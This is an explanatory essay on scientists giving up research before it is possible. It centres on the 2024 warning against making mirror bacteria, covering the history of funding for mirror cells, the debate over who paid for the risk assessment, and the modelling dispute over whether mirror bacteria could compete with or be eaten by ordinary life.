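# Scientists giving up a line of research before it is possible: mirror bacteria, earlier cases and AI

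## What does it mean to give up research before it is possible?

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical bacteria whose molecules would all be mirror images of the ones in ordinary living things. Nobody can make them yet. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should make them (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, 2024). They estimated that the ability was at least a decade away and warned that such bacteria might get past the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Some of the group had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, was one of four lead researchers on the only funded grant for mirror cells, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* (2025). Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that scientists rarely warn against a technology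 that some of them have spent years working towards.

Foreclosure is a decision not to pursue a capability, made before anyone can build it. Some researchers want to apply the idea to AI by ruling out superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work) before it exists. People often confuse foreclosure with other kinds of restraint that differ from it in important ways.

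A moratorium is an agreed pause in work already under way, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. In the 1970s, biologists held off certain DNA-splicing experiments that they could already do until they had met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on precautions. The conditions for ending a moratorium are hard to set. Alta Charo, a professor of law and bioethics, gave an example in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a September 2025 workshop. The organisers of a 2015 summit on human genome editing had advised a moratorium until there was a "societal consensus", but never said what would count as one. Charo considers a moratorium without criteria for ending it a veiled call for prohibition.

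A safety rule lets the work go ahead with precautions, such as a sealed laboratory or an organism that needs an artificial nutrient to live. Adamala and colleagues considered such precautions but still ruled out mirror bacteria, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures", because laboratories have accidents and someone could later remove an organism's safeguards.

Secrecy is also different, because the work continues and only the results are hidden. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research institute RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) call secrecy about mirror life infeasible, because the materials and skills are spread around the world, and destabilising, because hidden work breeds suspicion. A foreclosure more or less has to be public, since other laboratories can't join a restraint they don't know about.

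Scientists can also give up a line of research without a law against it. A 2024 article proposed this for mirror bacteria. Its writers had no authority over anyone else's laboratory, though they did ask governments to consider legislation. A legal ban can reach people whom an article fails to persuade, but legislators must define what they are banning, which is difficult when it does not exist. They have had trouble even with things that nearly existed. Charo recalled that early bans on human cloning, in the 1990s, often covered pure laboratory work, when the actual worry was about cloned babies.

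### Where restraint can act

Someone can stop a research project at four points: when scientists choose what to work on, when a funder pays, when a supplier sells the materials, and when the results come out.

Researchers and heads of laboratories choose which projects to pursue, so they can give one up with little sacrifice and without anyone's permission. Adamala's group, for example, stopped pursuing its own goal. The weakness of this kind of restraint is that it binds only the people whom the argument has convinced.

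Funders have wider influence because government agencies, charities and companies decide which proposals get money. Adamala and colleagues asked them to make clear that they would not support work aimed at mirror bacteria. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, suggests in *Risky Business* that funders also require a structured risk assessment in every proposal. Public funders can follow the example of private ones. According to Charo, American charities attached conditions to embryonic stem cell research before the federal government regulated it, and the government later adopted many of the same conditions. But as federal agencies pay for less research, they can attach conditions to less of it, and the US constitution limits what they can do by other means.

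Companies control the supply of materials. The 38 scientists recommended that governments consider monitoring purchases of the mirror-image building blocks of DNA and RNA. Charo preferred incentives where possible and pointed to a scheme that steers contracts towards DNA manufacturers with good security practices. She also mentioned insurers, who can decide where risky work happens, or whether it happens, by refusing to cover it. Unlike moral appeals, suppliers and insurers can obstruct a scientist who has money and no doubts about the work.

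Authors, journal editors and their advisers control publication, but by that stage it is too late to give up the research before it is possible. In 2011 two laboratories, one American and one Dutch, submitted papers on bird flu viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets. By the time the US government learned of the experiments from the submissions, the viruses already existed. Its biosecurity advisory board first recommended withholding the exact mutations from general readers, then, after revisions and consultation, supported publishing both papers. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist who sat on the board, described the case at the National Academies workshop.

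Still, research is easier to restrain than most activities, such as driving or using a smartphone. The law scholar Edward Parson observed in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article from the mid-2010s, that much science depends on public money and that researchers in a risky field tend to form small, close networks in which they can argue matters out.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The best argument for acting so early and the main problem with it both go back to *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, he argued, people must know that it has or will have them, and must be able to change the technology. He thought these two conditions seldom hold at once. In the early stages, when people can still change the technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify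 doing so. By the time the consequences are clear, "control has become costly and slow".

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the smog or the lead in the petrol. Now everyone knows about the harm, but changing the car means changing many other things that have grown up around it. Parson adds that a technology also gains firms and voters with an interest in keeping it. *The Closing Window* (2026) similarly warns that governments may lose the option of restraining AI, even if everyone by then agrees that they should.

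Collingridge thought control was still possible even though early prediction was hopeless, so he advised making decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and undone easily. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with his arguments. They list further remedies from his work, including keeping several technical options open so that society never depends on a single one.

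Foreclosure is the extreme case of this dilemma because both halves get worse. Cars already existed in 1908 and people could try them, whereas nobody can put a mirror bacterium in a dish and see what it does. Once cars are widespread, controlling them is slow and expensive, but a mirror bacterium that had begun to breed in the wild might be impossible to remove. Kalra and colleagues point out that the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible. They therefore see little protection in adaptive governance, the practice of adjusting rules as evidence comes in, since there would be few reliable warning signs. Collingridge's remedy was to proceed in ways that allow correction, but this helps little if the first serious mistake is permanent.

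What one gets in exchange is control at its cheapest. There is no mirror-bacteria industry to compensate and there are no customers to disappoint.

Scientists can easily reverse a foreclosure, because those who hold off this year can start next year. But Collingridge also wanted mistakes to show up quickly, and a mistaken foreclosure might never show up, because the experiment that would most directly expose it is the one everybody has agreed not to do. Nobody would see the lost benefits either.

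Croy's deeper objection is that if people really can predict nothing about a new technology, they have no reason to prefer one course over another and might as well choose at random. Caution has drawbacks, and it is justified only if someone can show that mistakes are likely enough and bad enough. Croy was arguing against Collingridge, but the objection applies more strongly to anyone who wants to rule out a whole line of research. They need a fairly good prediction about something that does not exist, because not knowing what it would do is not a sufficient reason to rule it out.

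Sometimes such a prediction is available. Parson notes that a new technology can do harm in familiar ways. A novel factory process, for example, may still give off pollutants that chemists understand. In other cases there is very little evidence to base a prediction on. When physicists were building powerful new particle colliders on Long Island and near Geneva, a few experts took seriously the possibility that collisions between heavy nuclei would set off a process that destroyed the Earth. Others called this extremely implausible or impossible. Specialists assessed the risk, and the experiments went ahead without disaster. Parson says this may have been sound risk management, or the assessment may have been closer to a ritual and the outcome luck.

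### Mirror molecules and mirror organisms

Whether mirror bacteria are more like the factory or the collider depends on some chemistry. If you lay one hand on top of the other with both palms up, the thumbs point in opposite directions, and no amount of turning will make the two hands coincide. Many molecules have this property, which chemists call chirality, or handedness. They come in two forms that have the same atoms joined in the same order but are mirror images of each other.

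The DNA and RNA of every known species contain the right-handed form of their sugars, and cells build proteins from left-handed amino acids (glycine, the simplest, has no handedness). Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, see no sign that these forms are better than their opposites. Mirror-image DNA would store genetic information just as well. Handedness matters because much of biology depends on one molecule binding to another, and a molecule of the wrong handedness tends to fit poorly, like a right hand in a left glove.

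Chemists have made and studied mirror-image molecules for decades, largely because they last longer than ordinary ones, which enzymes break down more easily. Cooper and Sweere cite a test in which researchers could still detect a tag of mirror-image DNA in pond water after a year, while an ordinary tag lasted a day. Several groups are working on mirror-image drugs because they would last longer in the body. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, rates the risk from mirror molecules as minimal because they do not reproduce.

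A mirror organism would feed, grow and multiply, but none exists. Chemists can make many of the smaller ingredients, but nobody has assembled a living cell, even an ordinary one, from separate molecules. Cooper and Sweere nonetheless think the long-range risks are unusually clear for a hypothetical technology, because biologists can test how mirror molecules behave around ordinary life without having a mirror bacterium. That makes the case more like Parson's factory than the collider, but the likeness to the factory is only partial, because biologists can learn something from a molecule in a test tube about whether an immune system would recognise a mirror bacterium, and much less about how the bacterium would fare in a forest.

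The gap between molecule and organism also makes a narrow foreclosure possible. Adamala and colleagues wanted no new restrictions on mirror-image drugs and similar research, and wanted most work on synthetic cells to continue. But good science in that gap can also be precursor research, meaning work with other aims that would bring a foreclosed capability closer. Michael Kay, a biochemist who is one of the 38, described the promise of mirror-image drugs at an immunology meeting in April 2026. In the same talk, he warned that technology enabling mirror cells could create major safety risks, according to a summary from the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2026).

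Somebody therefore has to set a red line, a stated boundary that research, or a system, must not cross. Drawing it at the finished organism, the obvious place, would leave no margin for error. At the National Academies workshop, the biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested that the line might fall earlier, at a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure in every cell that makes proteins. Other participants thought that large technical hurdles might still lie between a mirror ribosome and anything alive. An earlier line gives more protection but rules out more useful research, so deciding where to draw it requires a view on how dangerous the organism would be.

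Anyone who proposes giving up a line of research before it is possible first has to establish that the danger is real. The workshop's participants still disagreed widely about whether it was. One of them, Karl Thompson, said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking.

A laboratory that gives up a line of research prevents nothing if another goes ahead with it. Kalra and colleagues expect that some scientists may pursue mirror life anyway, because they reject the warnings or believe they can manage the risk, and that others might want it as a weapon.

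Adamala and colleagues wrote that mirror bacteria should stay unmade "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This condition for starting again is more definite than the genome-editing summit's condition of societal consensus. But Adamala and colleagues did not specify which findings would be compelling, who would judge them, or whether a risk one-tenth of the first estimate would still be too high.

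## Why did scientists who planned mirror bacteria turn against them?

Five years before they set that condition, some of the same scientists accepted public money to work towards a mirror cell. The warning they would later give had first been made 27 years before they accepted the money.

In 1992 a team at the Scripps Research Institute in California made an enzyme from HIV in both its natural and its mirror-image form, and found that each version cut only targets of matching handedness. James Brewster and Michael Laskowski, two chemists at Purdue University, responded in a letter to *Science*. They argued that mirror life should be as viable in the laboratory as ordinary life and that, if it escaped, it "would have a built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life". They advised anyone planning to make it to think the matter through first and to expect trouble from politicians, the public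 and fellow scientists. McCarty and Moorhouse quote the letter in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* and call it prophetic.

It had little effect. *Wired* magazine raised a similar worry in 2010, as James Smith, one of the 38, recalled in slides for the National Academies workshop, but synthetic biologists still did not take it seriously. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who later did much to change their minds, says in Ornes (2026), *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, that 20 years ago this was "almost a solely theoretical argument". Chemists could make a mirror protein but were still very far from making a mirror cell.

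### Funding for a mirror cell

In 2018 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in the US, invited proposals for building a synthetic cell, a living cell assembled from non-living parts. Applicants first had to compete for a place at an intensive workshop, according to the National Academies' *Reflections on the National Science Foundation's Understanding the Rules of Life Program* (2023). About 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in northern Virginia in February 2019. Mirror life became a favourite idea, though they had not come to discuss it in particular. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California, told Ornes. The group recommended that the NSF fund a handful of laboratories to begin the work.

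Scientists wanted to make mirror bacteria partly for practical reasons. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass recall hoping for drugs that the body would not break down, and for cells they could study with much less contamination because ordinary organisms would hardly interact with them. But much of the interest was curiosity. Adamala told Zadeh in *The Doomsday Organism* that anyone who could make a mirror cell would understand every step needed to make life. Eric Kool, a Stanford chemist, wrote on his website that with a billion dollars and a decade he would build a team to try it, because it "would be fun, and likely useful as well".

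The NSF awarded the project $4 million over four years. Some accounts put the grant at $3 million, perhaps because the share for the University of California San Diego alone was $2.8 million. *Researchers 'Handed' $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis*, Dillon's announcement from the university, names five scientists on the project: Neal Devaraj, Farren Isaacs, Irene Chen, Jonathan Karr and Adamala. All except Karr were among the 38 who signed the 2024 article. In the grant abstract, reproduced in the grants database Grantome, the researchers undertook to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells".

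They promised to assess "the risks and rewards of mirror life" and to look for gaps in the ethical, legal and environmental rules. They also planned a bioethics panel led by a sociologist and a museum exhibition called *The Mirror World*. The project had chemists, biologists, a sociologist and an artist, but the announcement lists no immunologist.

Other governments paid for related work. The National Natural Science Foundation of China supported research on mirror versions of the machinery that copies and reads genes, and the German research ministry funded MirrorBio, a European consortium with similar goals. The money was not necessarily for mirror bacteria. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in Hangzhou makes mirror-image molecules, insists that such work is quite distinct from making mirror life.

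### The attempt at refutation

The doubts came from outside the project. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had worried about his own inventions before. In 2013 he pioneered the use of gene editing to build a gene drive, which can spread a genetic change through a whole wild population. Almost immediately, he argued against using it for profit until there were proper safeguards.

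Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. According to Ornes, someone on its biosecurity team suggested looking at mirror life, and in 2019 it began to fund Esvelt's biosecurity work, which included this question. The New York Times (2024) had instead reported that Esvelt became worried and took his concerns to Open Philanthropy. The two accounts could both be true of different moments, but the order matters to anyone who suspects that the funder set out to find a catastrophic risk.

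Esvelt read about microbial growth, predators and immunity, mostly outside his expertise, and grew more worried as he read. In February 2022 he laid out the argument to Relman, hoping to hear what he had missed, but Relman couldn't tell him. Relman then put the problem to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he knew well, expecting that one of them had already thought about it and would see the flaw. "Something about it was new to every person," he told Ornes.

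Relman then worked with Jack Szostak, a Nobel-winning chemist at the University of Chicago, and a group that included Adamala, to see whether anyone could make a good case that mirror life was not a threat to humanity. This became a formal exercise through late 2023 and early 2024, in which the organisers asked specialists to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would pose an existential threat if anyone built them. The participants spent weeks going through the scientific literature. "We've all done our best to shoot it down," Vaughn Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told The New York Times. "And we failed."

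Most of them were sceptical at first, and they changed their minds at different speeds. Jonathan Jones, a British plant biologist, initially thought the discussion sounded like science fiction. In early 2024, Relman and James Wagstaff, a structural biologist at Open Philanthropy, visited Glass to make the case. They went through arguments and counterarguments, and Glass began to feel ill at the thought of where 20 years of his work might lead. Adamala had no single moment when she changed her mind. She says she is embarrassed that she was not the one to raise the risk.

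This failure to refute the hypothesis is some evidence for it, but weaker evidence than it might seem. The participants could check the argument against what biologists know about ordinary bacteria, immune deficiencies and isolated mirror molecules, but not against a mirror bacterium. The hypothesis could have survived because it is true or because the literature lacks the result that would refute it. The author list also includes only people who were persuaded, so it does not show how many specialists heard the argument and were not convinced.

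Several of the people who checked whether mirror bacteria would be dangerous badly wanted the answer to be no. Adamala and Glass had built careers around synthetic cells and had nothing obvious to gain from announcing that one kind was too dangerous to make. The NSF grant was due to end in August 2023, so unless the agency extended it, they were giving up a hope for future work more than current funding. Their warning still counts for more because they were arguing against their own plans.

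### Why nobody had noticed

Glass thinks the danger went unnoticed because scientists in different disciplines did not know what the others were doing. Chemists had not realised how far the cell builders had got, and the cell builders had not realised how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become. "We tend to be siloed," he told Ornes. A chemist could therefore spend years making mirror proteins, reasonably assuming that nobody would have a cell to put them in.

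Glass said there wasn't "an immunologist or an infectious disease person in the room" at the 2019 workshop either. He thinks he came closest, because he works with disease-causing bacteria, but he doesn't study how they infect people. Ethicists attended and could ask whether an organism was dangerous, but they needed someone else to tell them what it would do in the bloodstream.

Consulting one immunologist might not have been enough to raise concern. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at Pittsburgh, was unworried when he first heard about mirror life in 2024, because mammals can make antibodies against practically any shape. "Who cares if it's a mirror?" he recalls thinking. Szostak told Marshall (2025), in *The story of mirror life*, that he first thought a mirror bacterium could hardly cause disease, because germs need highly evolved equipment to do so. Researchers trying to build cells were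 also reassured by the rule that organisms made in laboratories are usually too fragile to last long outside.

These beliefs are all reasonable for ordinary bacteria. Hand changed his mind when he looked at the immune response before antibodies are made, because the cells that first detect an invader also rely on handedness. Szostak and his colleagues concluded that a germ the body fails to notice may not need special adaptations to cause an infection. And a weak organism might still multiply if hardly anything kills it. Whether these replies are right depends on the biology, but the earlier beliefs explain how so many capable people could miss the problem or quickly dismiss it. Each had a good reason from their own field to think that the risk was either for someone else to consider or not a concern.

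The appeal of the project probably made this worse. In their grant abstract, the researchers listed the "improved stability" of mirror drugs among the benefits. That stability comes from the same mismatch with ordinary biology that later made them fear mirror organisms.

### What the 38 published

In the second half of 2024, while the group was writing, its members began briefing governments. Relman briefed officials at the White House, people in the defence community and the National Security Agency. Others met the NSF and the National Institutes of Health. According to Glass, they also briefed the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments and Brazilian science funders, and reached the Chinese government indirectly. "We were trying to not blindside anybody," he told Ornes. A few weeks before publication, he addressed the security committee of an American synthetic biology consortium,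 whose members had to keep the talk confidential. Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist who heard it, told Zadeh that she was horrified.

The article came out on 12 December 2024, together with a 299-page technical report. Adamala and colleagues concluded that mirror bacteria would probably evade many immune defences and many natural predators. They could not rule out that such a bacterium would spread across many ecosystems and fatally infect people along with a large share of the world's plants and animals. Even one with a much narrower range might do irreversible harm. They thought that mirror antibiotics and other countermeasures could protect some people and crops, but that nobody could deploy them throughout the natural world.

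They weighed this against rather small benefits. A mirror bacterium might produce mirror-image drugs, but chemists can already make such molecules by other means.

"Cannot rule out" is a much weaker claim than the hypothesis the specialists had tried to refute, and the technical report is just as guarded. McCarty and Moorhouse note that it uses the words "may" and "possible" hundreds of times. The article doesn't estimate the probability of the worst case. Its argument is that mirror bacteria could plausibly cause enormous and permanent harm, and that giving them up would mean losing little of value.

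The recommendations were firmer. The group wanted a rule against research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and it wanted to stop anyone from first making either a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins. Government controls should also leave several difficult, slow and expensive steps in the way of anyone who tried, and regulators would have to review these controls regularly as science advanced. The group wanted to protect work on mirror-image drugs and ordinary synthetic cells, and it suggested new research on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and how to detect mirror bacteria if prevention failed. Scientists could do all of this without making a mirror bacterium. The group also wanted any work on countermeasures done openly, with international partners, so that other countries would trust it.

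The article's estimate that mirror bacteria were "at least a decade" away assumed large investments and major technical advances. In slides for the National Academies, members of the group estimated 15 to 30 years by default, and more than 10 years even with a dedicated effort costing $500 million to $1 billion. Marshall reports estimates of 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the steps turn out to be hard. Markus Schmidt of Biofaction, a research and communication company in Vienna, thinks mirror bacteria are further off than the group suggests, since nobody has come close to making even an ordinary cell from scratch. He would rather biologists dealt with more pressing problems.

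Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London who was not one of the authors, by contrast sees the time left before mirror bacteria are possible as a reason to discuss the risks now. She told Marshall that scientists usually consult the public when a product is nearly ready for market, and by then careers and a lot of money depend on it. She called the early warning "a textbook case of responsible science in action".

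### Who paid, and who knew

Open Philanthropy's records show four grants, totalling $451,571, for a collaboration with Esvelt's laboratory that was not limited to mirror life. Wagstaff, an Open Philanthropy employee, helped make the case to Glass. Under its new name, the organization also backs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that scientists in the group helped found and that Smith now runs. The Sloan Foundation, another backer, also names Wagstaff in *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund*, its record of a 2024 grant.

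The fund in turn paid for the National Academies workshop where doubters spoke, and it supported Fin Moorhouse while he researched *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Fewer assessments are unconnected to this money than the number of publications suggests.

Critics of the funding worry more about the funder's outlook than about bribery. Coefficient Giving is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to wherever it does the most good. Many of the movement's supporters are longtermists, who give great weight to people who might live in the distant future. On that view, if billions of future lives are at stake, even a tiny chance of extinction can matter more than a certain harm today. Zadeh suggests that the dispute over mirror life may be as much about this worldview as about science. Alexander Titus, a member of the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology,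 calls mirror life a "doomsday scenario" that distracts from measurable threats, and fears that biosecurity experts are raising false alarms that will lead people to ignore real ones. Andrew Ellington, the biochemist who suggested an early red line at the workshop, told Ornes that mirror life is "about position 382 on my list" of possible harms to the human race.

Esvelt does sometimes argue like a longtermist. He told Ornes that no small fraction of the economy is worth risking "the entire future of humanity integrated over time". But the case in *Science* doesn't depend on longtermism, because lethal infections across a large share of living species would be a disaster for people alive now. Lentzos supports a ban simply because the benefits are limited and the risks very large. Longtermism matters more to someone who thinks the danger is real but extremely improbable, because it affects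 how small a chance is still worth acting on.

The money also doesn't explain why the synthetic biologists changed their minds. In *Risks of mirror bacteria*, its statement on the article, the Venter Institute (JCVI) says that neither it nor its staff received funding for this research, and Glass had more reason than most to hope the worry was mistaken. A funder can have more influence over which dangers anyone examines at all. Nobody else had paid for a serious study of this one in the 27 years after Brewster and Laskowski's letter. Open Philanthropy may have been unusually alert or unusually easy to alarm, and only the biological evidence can show which.

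The secrecy is harder to defend for the whole period. For nearly three years, from the dinner near Washington to publication, the argument spread mostly through private meetings. This was sensible at first, because Esvelt might have been wrong and a false alarm could have damaged useful work on mirror-image drugs. But by the second half of 2024, security officials were hearing about the danger before most biologists had a chance to check the argument for mistakes. The technical report and the recommendation to stop came out together, before the meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore that were meant to scrutinise the findings. Some of the authors were helping to plan those meetings.

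The group replies that it could not have kept quiet for good and did not try to. It warned in the technical report that, if nobody raised concerns, well-meaning scientists would probably make mirror bacteria in the ordinary course of their work. Publication would give little help to anyone malicious while the technical obstacles were still so high. The group also asked other scientists to find errors. Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38, told Zadeh that an error "would have been great for the world", but that none had turned up.

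Some have objected. In a report by the immunologists' association AAI (2025), Perrin complained that the authors had said too little about the immune system's ability to respond, what makes a germ virulent and the many drugs available. The point about drugs is the weakest, because Adamala and colleagues did discuss them, and the problem they saw was treating whole ecosystems. Zhu, who was not among the 38, wrote in *Nature* in September 2025 that scientists should not let anxiety cloud their judgment of what remains unknown.

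Some of these unknowns could be resolved soon. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, supports a halt but wants to replace speculation with data. He said in *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) that the next thing to check is whether the immune system really would fail to detect a mirror bacterium, which he said "shouldn't be hard" with a laboratory and some funding.

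## Could mirror bacteria feed, and could other life digest or fight them?

A mirror bacterium that evaded every immune system would still need food and would still have to survive the organisms that eat bacteria. People who doubt the danger often argue either that mirror bacteria could not live on ordinary food or that ordinary organisms could adapt to eat mirror bacteria. Both claims are about digesting molecules of the opposite handedness, but the first concerns how fast mirror bacteria would multiply and the second concerns what would kill them. Either would lower the risk if true, and each needs its own evidence.

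### Could mirror bacteria live on ordinary food?

Much of what bacteria eat comes from other living things, so its molecules have a handedness that would fit a mirror bacterium's enzymes badly. But some nutrients are achiral, meaning they have no handedness, and both ordinary and mirror organisms could use them. Yasmine Belkaid, president of the Institut Pasteur in Paris and one of the 38 scientists, told AAI that one of the most important things the group learned was that mirror bacteria would find more to eat than anyone had thought, perhaps enough to grow inside the human body.

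Even if a mirror bacterium could grow, it might not be able to compete with ordinary bacteria. It could use only some of the available nutrients, while ordinary bacteria would consume those as well as the rest.

Researchers can't feed a mirror bacterium, but they can run an equivalent test by giving mirror-image food to an ordinary one. Chemistry works the same in a mirror, so the ordinary bacterium should grow as well on that food as its mirror twin would on ordinary food. A set of sceptical slides published by the National Academies includes an experiment of this kind, in which researchers gave one species of ordinary bacterium either normal or mirror-image glucose, with or without amino acids of the matching kind. It grew very poorly on the mirror-image food.

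This is one of the few measurements in the dispute, and it supports the sceptics. But the slides describe the species as an extreme case and note that few studies have compared growth in this way. Glucose and nearly all amino acids are handed, so the experiment shows how much a mirror bacterium might lose on handed food, but little about how far achiral nutrients would make up for it.

In May 2026 Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues, a group based mainly in Barcelona, used mathematical models to explore what would happen if a few mirror bacteria entered an ecosystem already occupied by ordinary bacteria. Their paper, *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, contains no experiments. The models include food molecules of ordinary handedness, their mirror images and achiral nutrients. In one model the ecosystem is sealed and dead cells turn back into food. In another, food flows in while food and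 cells wash out, and a third adds many resident species. A fourth adds a predator that eats only ordinary bacteria, and a fifth has immune cells hunting mirror bacteria in animal tissue.

Most of these models start from a stable community, in which each resident species multiplies as fast as it dies. If a few mirror copies of one resident enter, they can use achiral nutrients as well as the original can, so these nutrients give neither an advantage. The copies do worse than the original on ordinary handed food. They would do better on mirror-image food, but there is hardly any because almost nothing alive makes it. The copies can therefore spread only if they gain more by dying less often than they lose by eating less well.

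As a hypothetical example, suppose resident bacteria reproduce at 10% a day and die at 10% a day, while mirror bacteria reproduce at only 6%. If the mirror bacteria also die at 10% a day, their numbers fall by 4% a day and they soon disappear. If they die at 4% a day, their numbers rise by 2% a day, even though they feed less well than the resident bacteria.

In the first version of their abstract, Pla-Mauri and colleagues wrote that mirror life "faces severe limitations" and concluded that its widespread establishment was "highly unlikely". They described the living world as a strong barrier, in addition to the difficulty of building a mirror organism. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* likewise reported that, according to the new modelling, natural cells would outcompete mirror ones in the wild.

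### The reply about death rates

In July, six scientists replied in *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"* (Agashe, Binder and colleagues, 2026). They called the models a valuable contribution and did not dispute the mathematics, but they objected to the conclusions drawn from it.

They pointed out that the models in which mirror bacteria fail assume that mirror and ordinary bacteria die at the same rate. Under that assumption, an organism that eats less well than its rivals has to lose, whatever else the model contains. But much bacterial death in nature is chirality-dependent mortality, or death from causes that rely on molecular handedness, such as viruses, predators and immune attack. The 2024 warning was about an organism that would largely escape these causes, so a model without them leaves out the advantage that worried the scientists.

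When Pla-Mauri and colleagues did include a predator that ate only ordinary bacteria, mirror bacteria could sometimes invade. The commenters noted that ecologists have expected this kind of result since the 1970s, because a weaker competitor can move in if a predator leaves it alone and keeps eating the strongest one. In their main text, Pla-Mauri and colleagues treated the result as a special case that mostly applies when an ecosystem is already damaged or a predator is unusually powerful. The commenters replied that in crowded environments, and inside animals, this sort of killing is often the main way bacteria die.

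Agashe and colleagues are right that the models don't show that mirror bacteria would fail. In the models, the outcome depends on whether the loss from poor feeding is larger than the gain from fewer deaths, and nobody has measured either for a mirror bacterium. The 2024 technical report's finding that mirror bacteria could plausibly invade many environments has the same weakness, because it also depends on estimates of how many deaths they would avoid. The commenters are hardly neutral, since all six helped to write the technical report and one of them, Damon Binder, works for Coefficient Giving, which has funded much of the work on this risk.

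The Barcelona group had already changed some of its wording after earlier comments. By 30 June, the abstract of *Ecological constraints to mirror life* said only that mirror life "might face" severe limitations, and the sentence with "highly unlikely" was gone. But the commenters found that a table caption in the second version still said invasion "is highly unlikely under realistic conditions". They also complained that the group had put two relevant case studies in the supplement and given them one sentence in the main text. In both, mirror bacteria could spread if their survival advantage was large enough.

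In a fuller version of the supplement, probably later than the one the commenters read, Pla-Mauri and colleagues address the argument about predators, though they do not present this as a reply. They say that a mirror organism can spread only if it gains more from escaping death than it loses on food, and they argue that the gain would seldom be big enough. They compared published laboratory measurements of how fast single-celled predators remove their prey with how fast the prey can grow, and concluded that predation would have to be exceptionally strong for mirror bacteria to spread. They added that predators catch prey more easily in a small laboratory vessel than in the wild, where prey can hide, so rates in the wild are probably lower.

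This argument is better than the one in the original abstract because it is about the size of the effect, but it has weaknesses. By the group's own summary of the data, at least a quarter of the measurements exceed the level it calls unusually strong, so predation that strong does not look exceptional. The measurements are also per predator, and total predation depends on how many predators there are. The prey were algae and other plankton. The calculation leaves out viruses, which the commenters listed among the main killers of bacteria.

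The two groups also disagreed about some indirect evidence. Nobody has ever found a "shadow biosphere", a hidden second kind of life with a different chemistry, and Pla-Mauri and colleagues took this as a sign that such life could not compete. Agashe and colleagues thought the inference weak. They replied that mirror life may be absent simply because ordinary life has no way of evolving into it, since a cell would have to reverse nearly all its molecules at once. Pla-Mauri and colleagues also argued that a diverse mix of species acts as a barrier to newcomers. Agashe and colleagues answered that diversity may help, but foreign species still invade very diverse places, including the tropics.

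Other scientists have drawn reassurance from the possibility that mirror life already exists on Earth. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, point out that biologists cannot grow an estimated 99% of microbes with current techniques, and suggest that some of these may need food of the other handedness. If mirror life is already here, they suggest, other life might be able to cope with it, and making more would be less dangerous. They stress that they have no evidence for this. Both the absence of mirror life and its possible presence can be taken as reassuring, but neither is a strong reason for reassurance until someone finds mirror life or has good reason to think that it arose and died out.

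### Could ordinary organisms learn to eat mirror bacteria?

If mirror bacteria did spread, they would be a large supply of food that nothing was using, and one might expect something to evolve to eat them. The LessWrong post *Mirror Organisms Are Not Immune to Predation* makes this case in some detail. (Its author credits Gemini 2.5 Pro, an AI model from Google, as co-author.)

The post argues from the contents of a bacterial cell, using figures for the common gut bacterium *E. coli*. Fats supply about 27% of the calories. The post treats them as largely achiral, so a predator could burn them straight away and survive while it adapted to the rest. Carbohydrates supply only about 7%, but bacteria have evolved the ability to use mirror-image glucose at least twice, even though it is very rare in nature. Proteins supply the remaining two-thirds. Many organisms already have enzymes called racemases,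 which turn amino acids of one handedness into the other, and evolution might adapt these to deal with mirror proteins. The author thought mirror bacteria would probably still have a large advantage, but that nature might reach a new balance sooner than people feared.

A commenter, djbinder, replied that using a few small molecules is very different from digesting a whole cell. A racemase works on single amino acids, so a predator would first have to break the mirror proteins into amino acids and bring them into its own cells. Its existing enzymes are the wrong shape to break down mirror proteins. Some mirror-image amino acids are also poisonous to many organisms, and racemases work in both directions, so the predator would have to keep its racemases from producing more of the harmful form.

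The weakest part of the argument was about fats. It relied on triglycerides, achiral fats that animals and plants store for energy. According to djbinder, *E. coli* and most other bacteria don't contain any, and the fatty molecules in their membranes are handed. The predator would therefore lack most of the food that was supposed to keep it alive while it adapted.

The commenter, djbinder, also quoted the 2024 technical report, which discusses a tiny worm that eats bacteria and digests them with many dozens of different enzymes. To eat mirror bacteria, the worm would need new versions of many of these enzymes, which would take more than a handful of mutations. The report calls it doubtful that such worms could manage this even over millions of years. The post's author thanked djbinder and added a note at the top directing readers to the reply.

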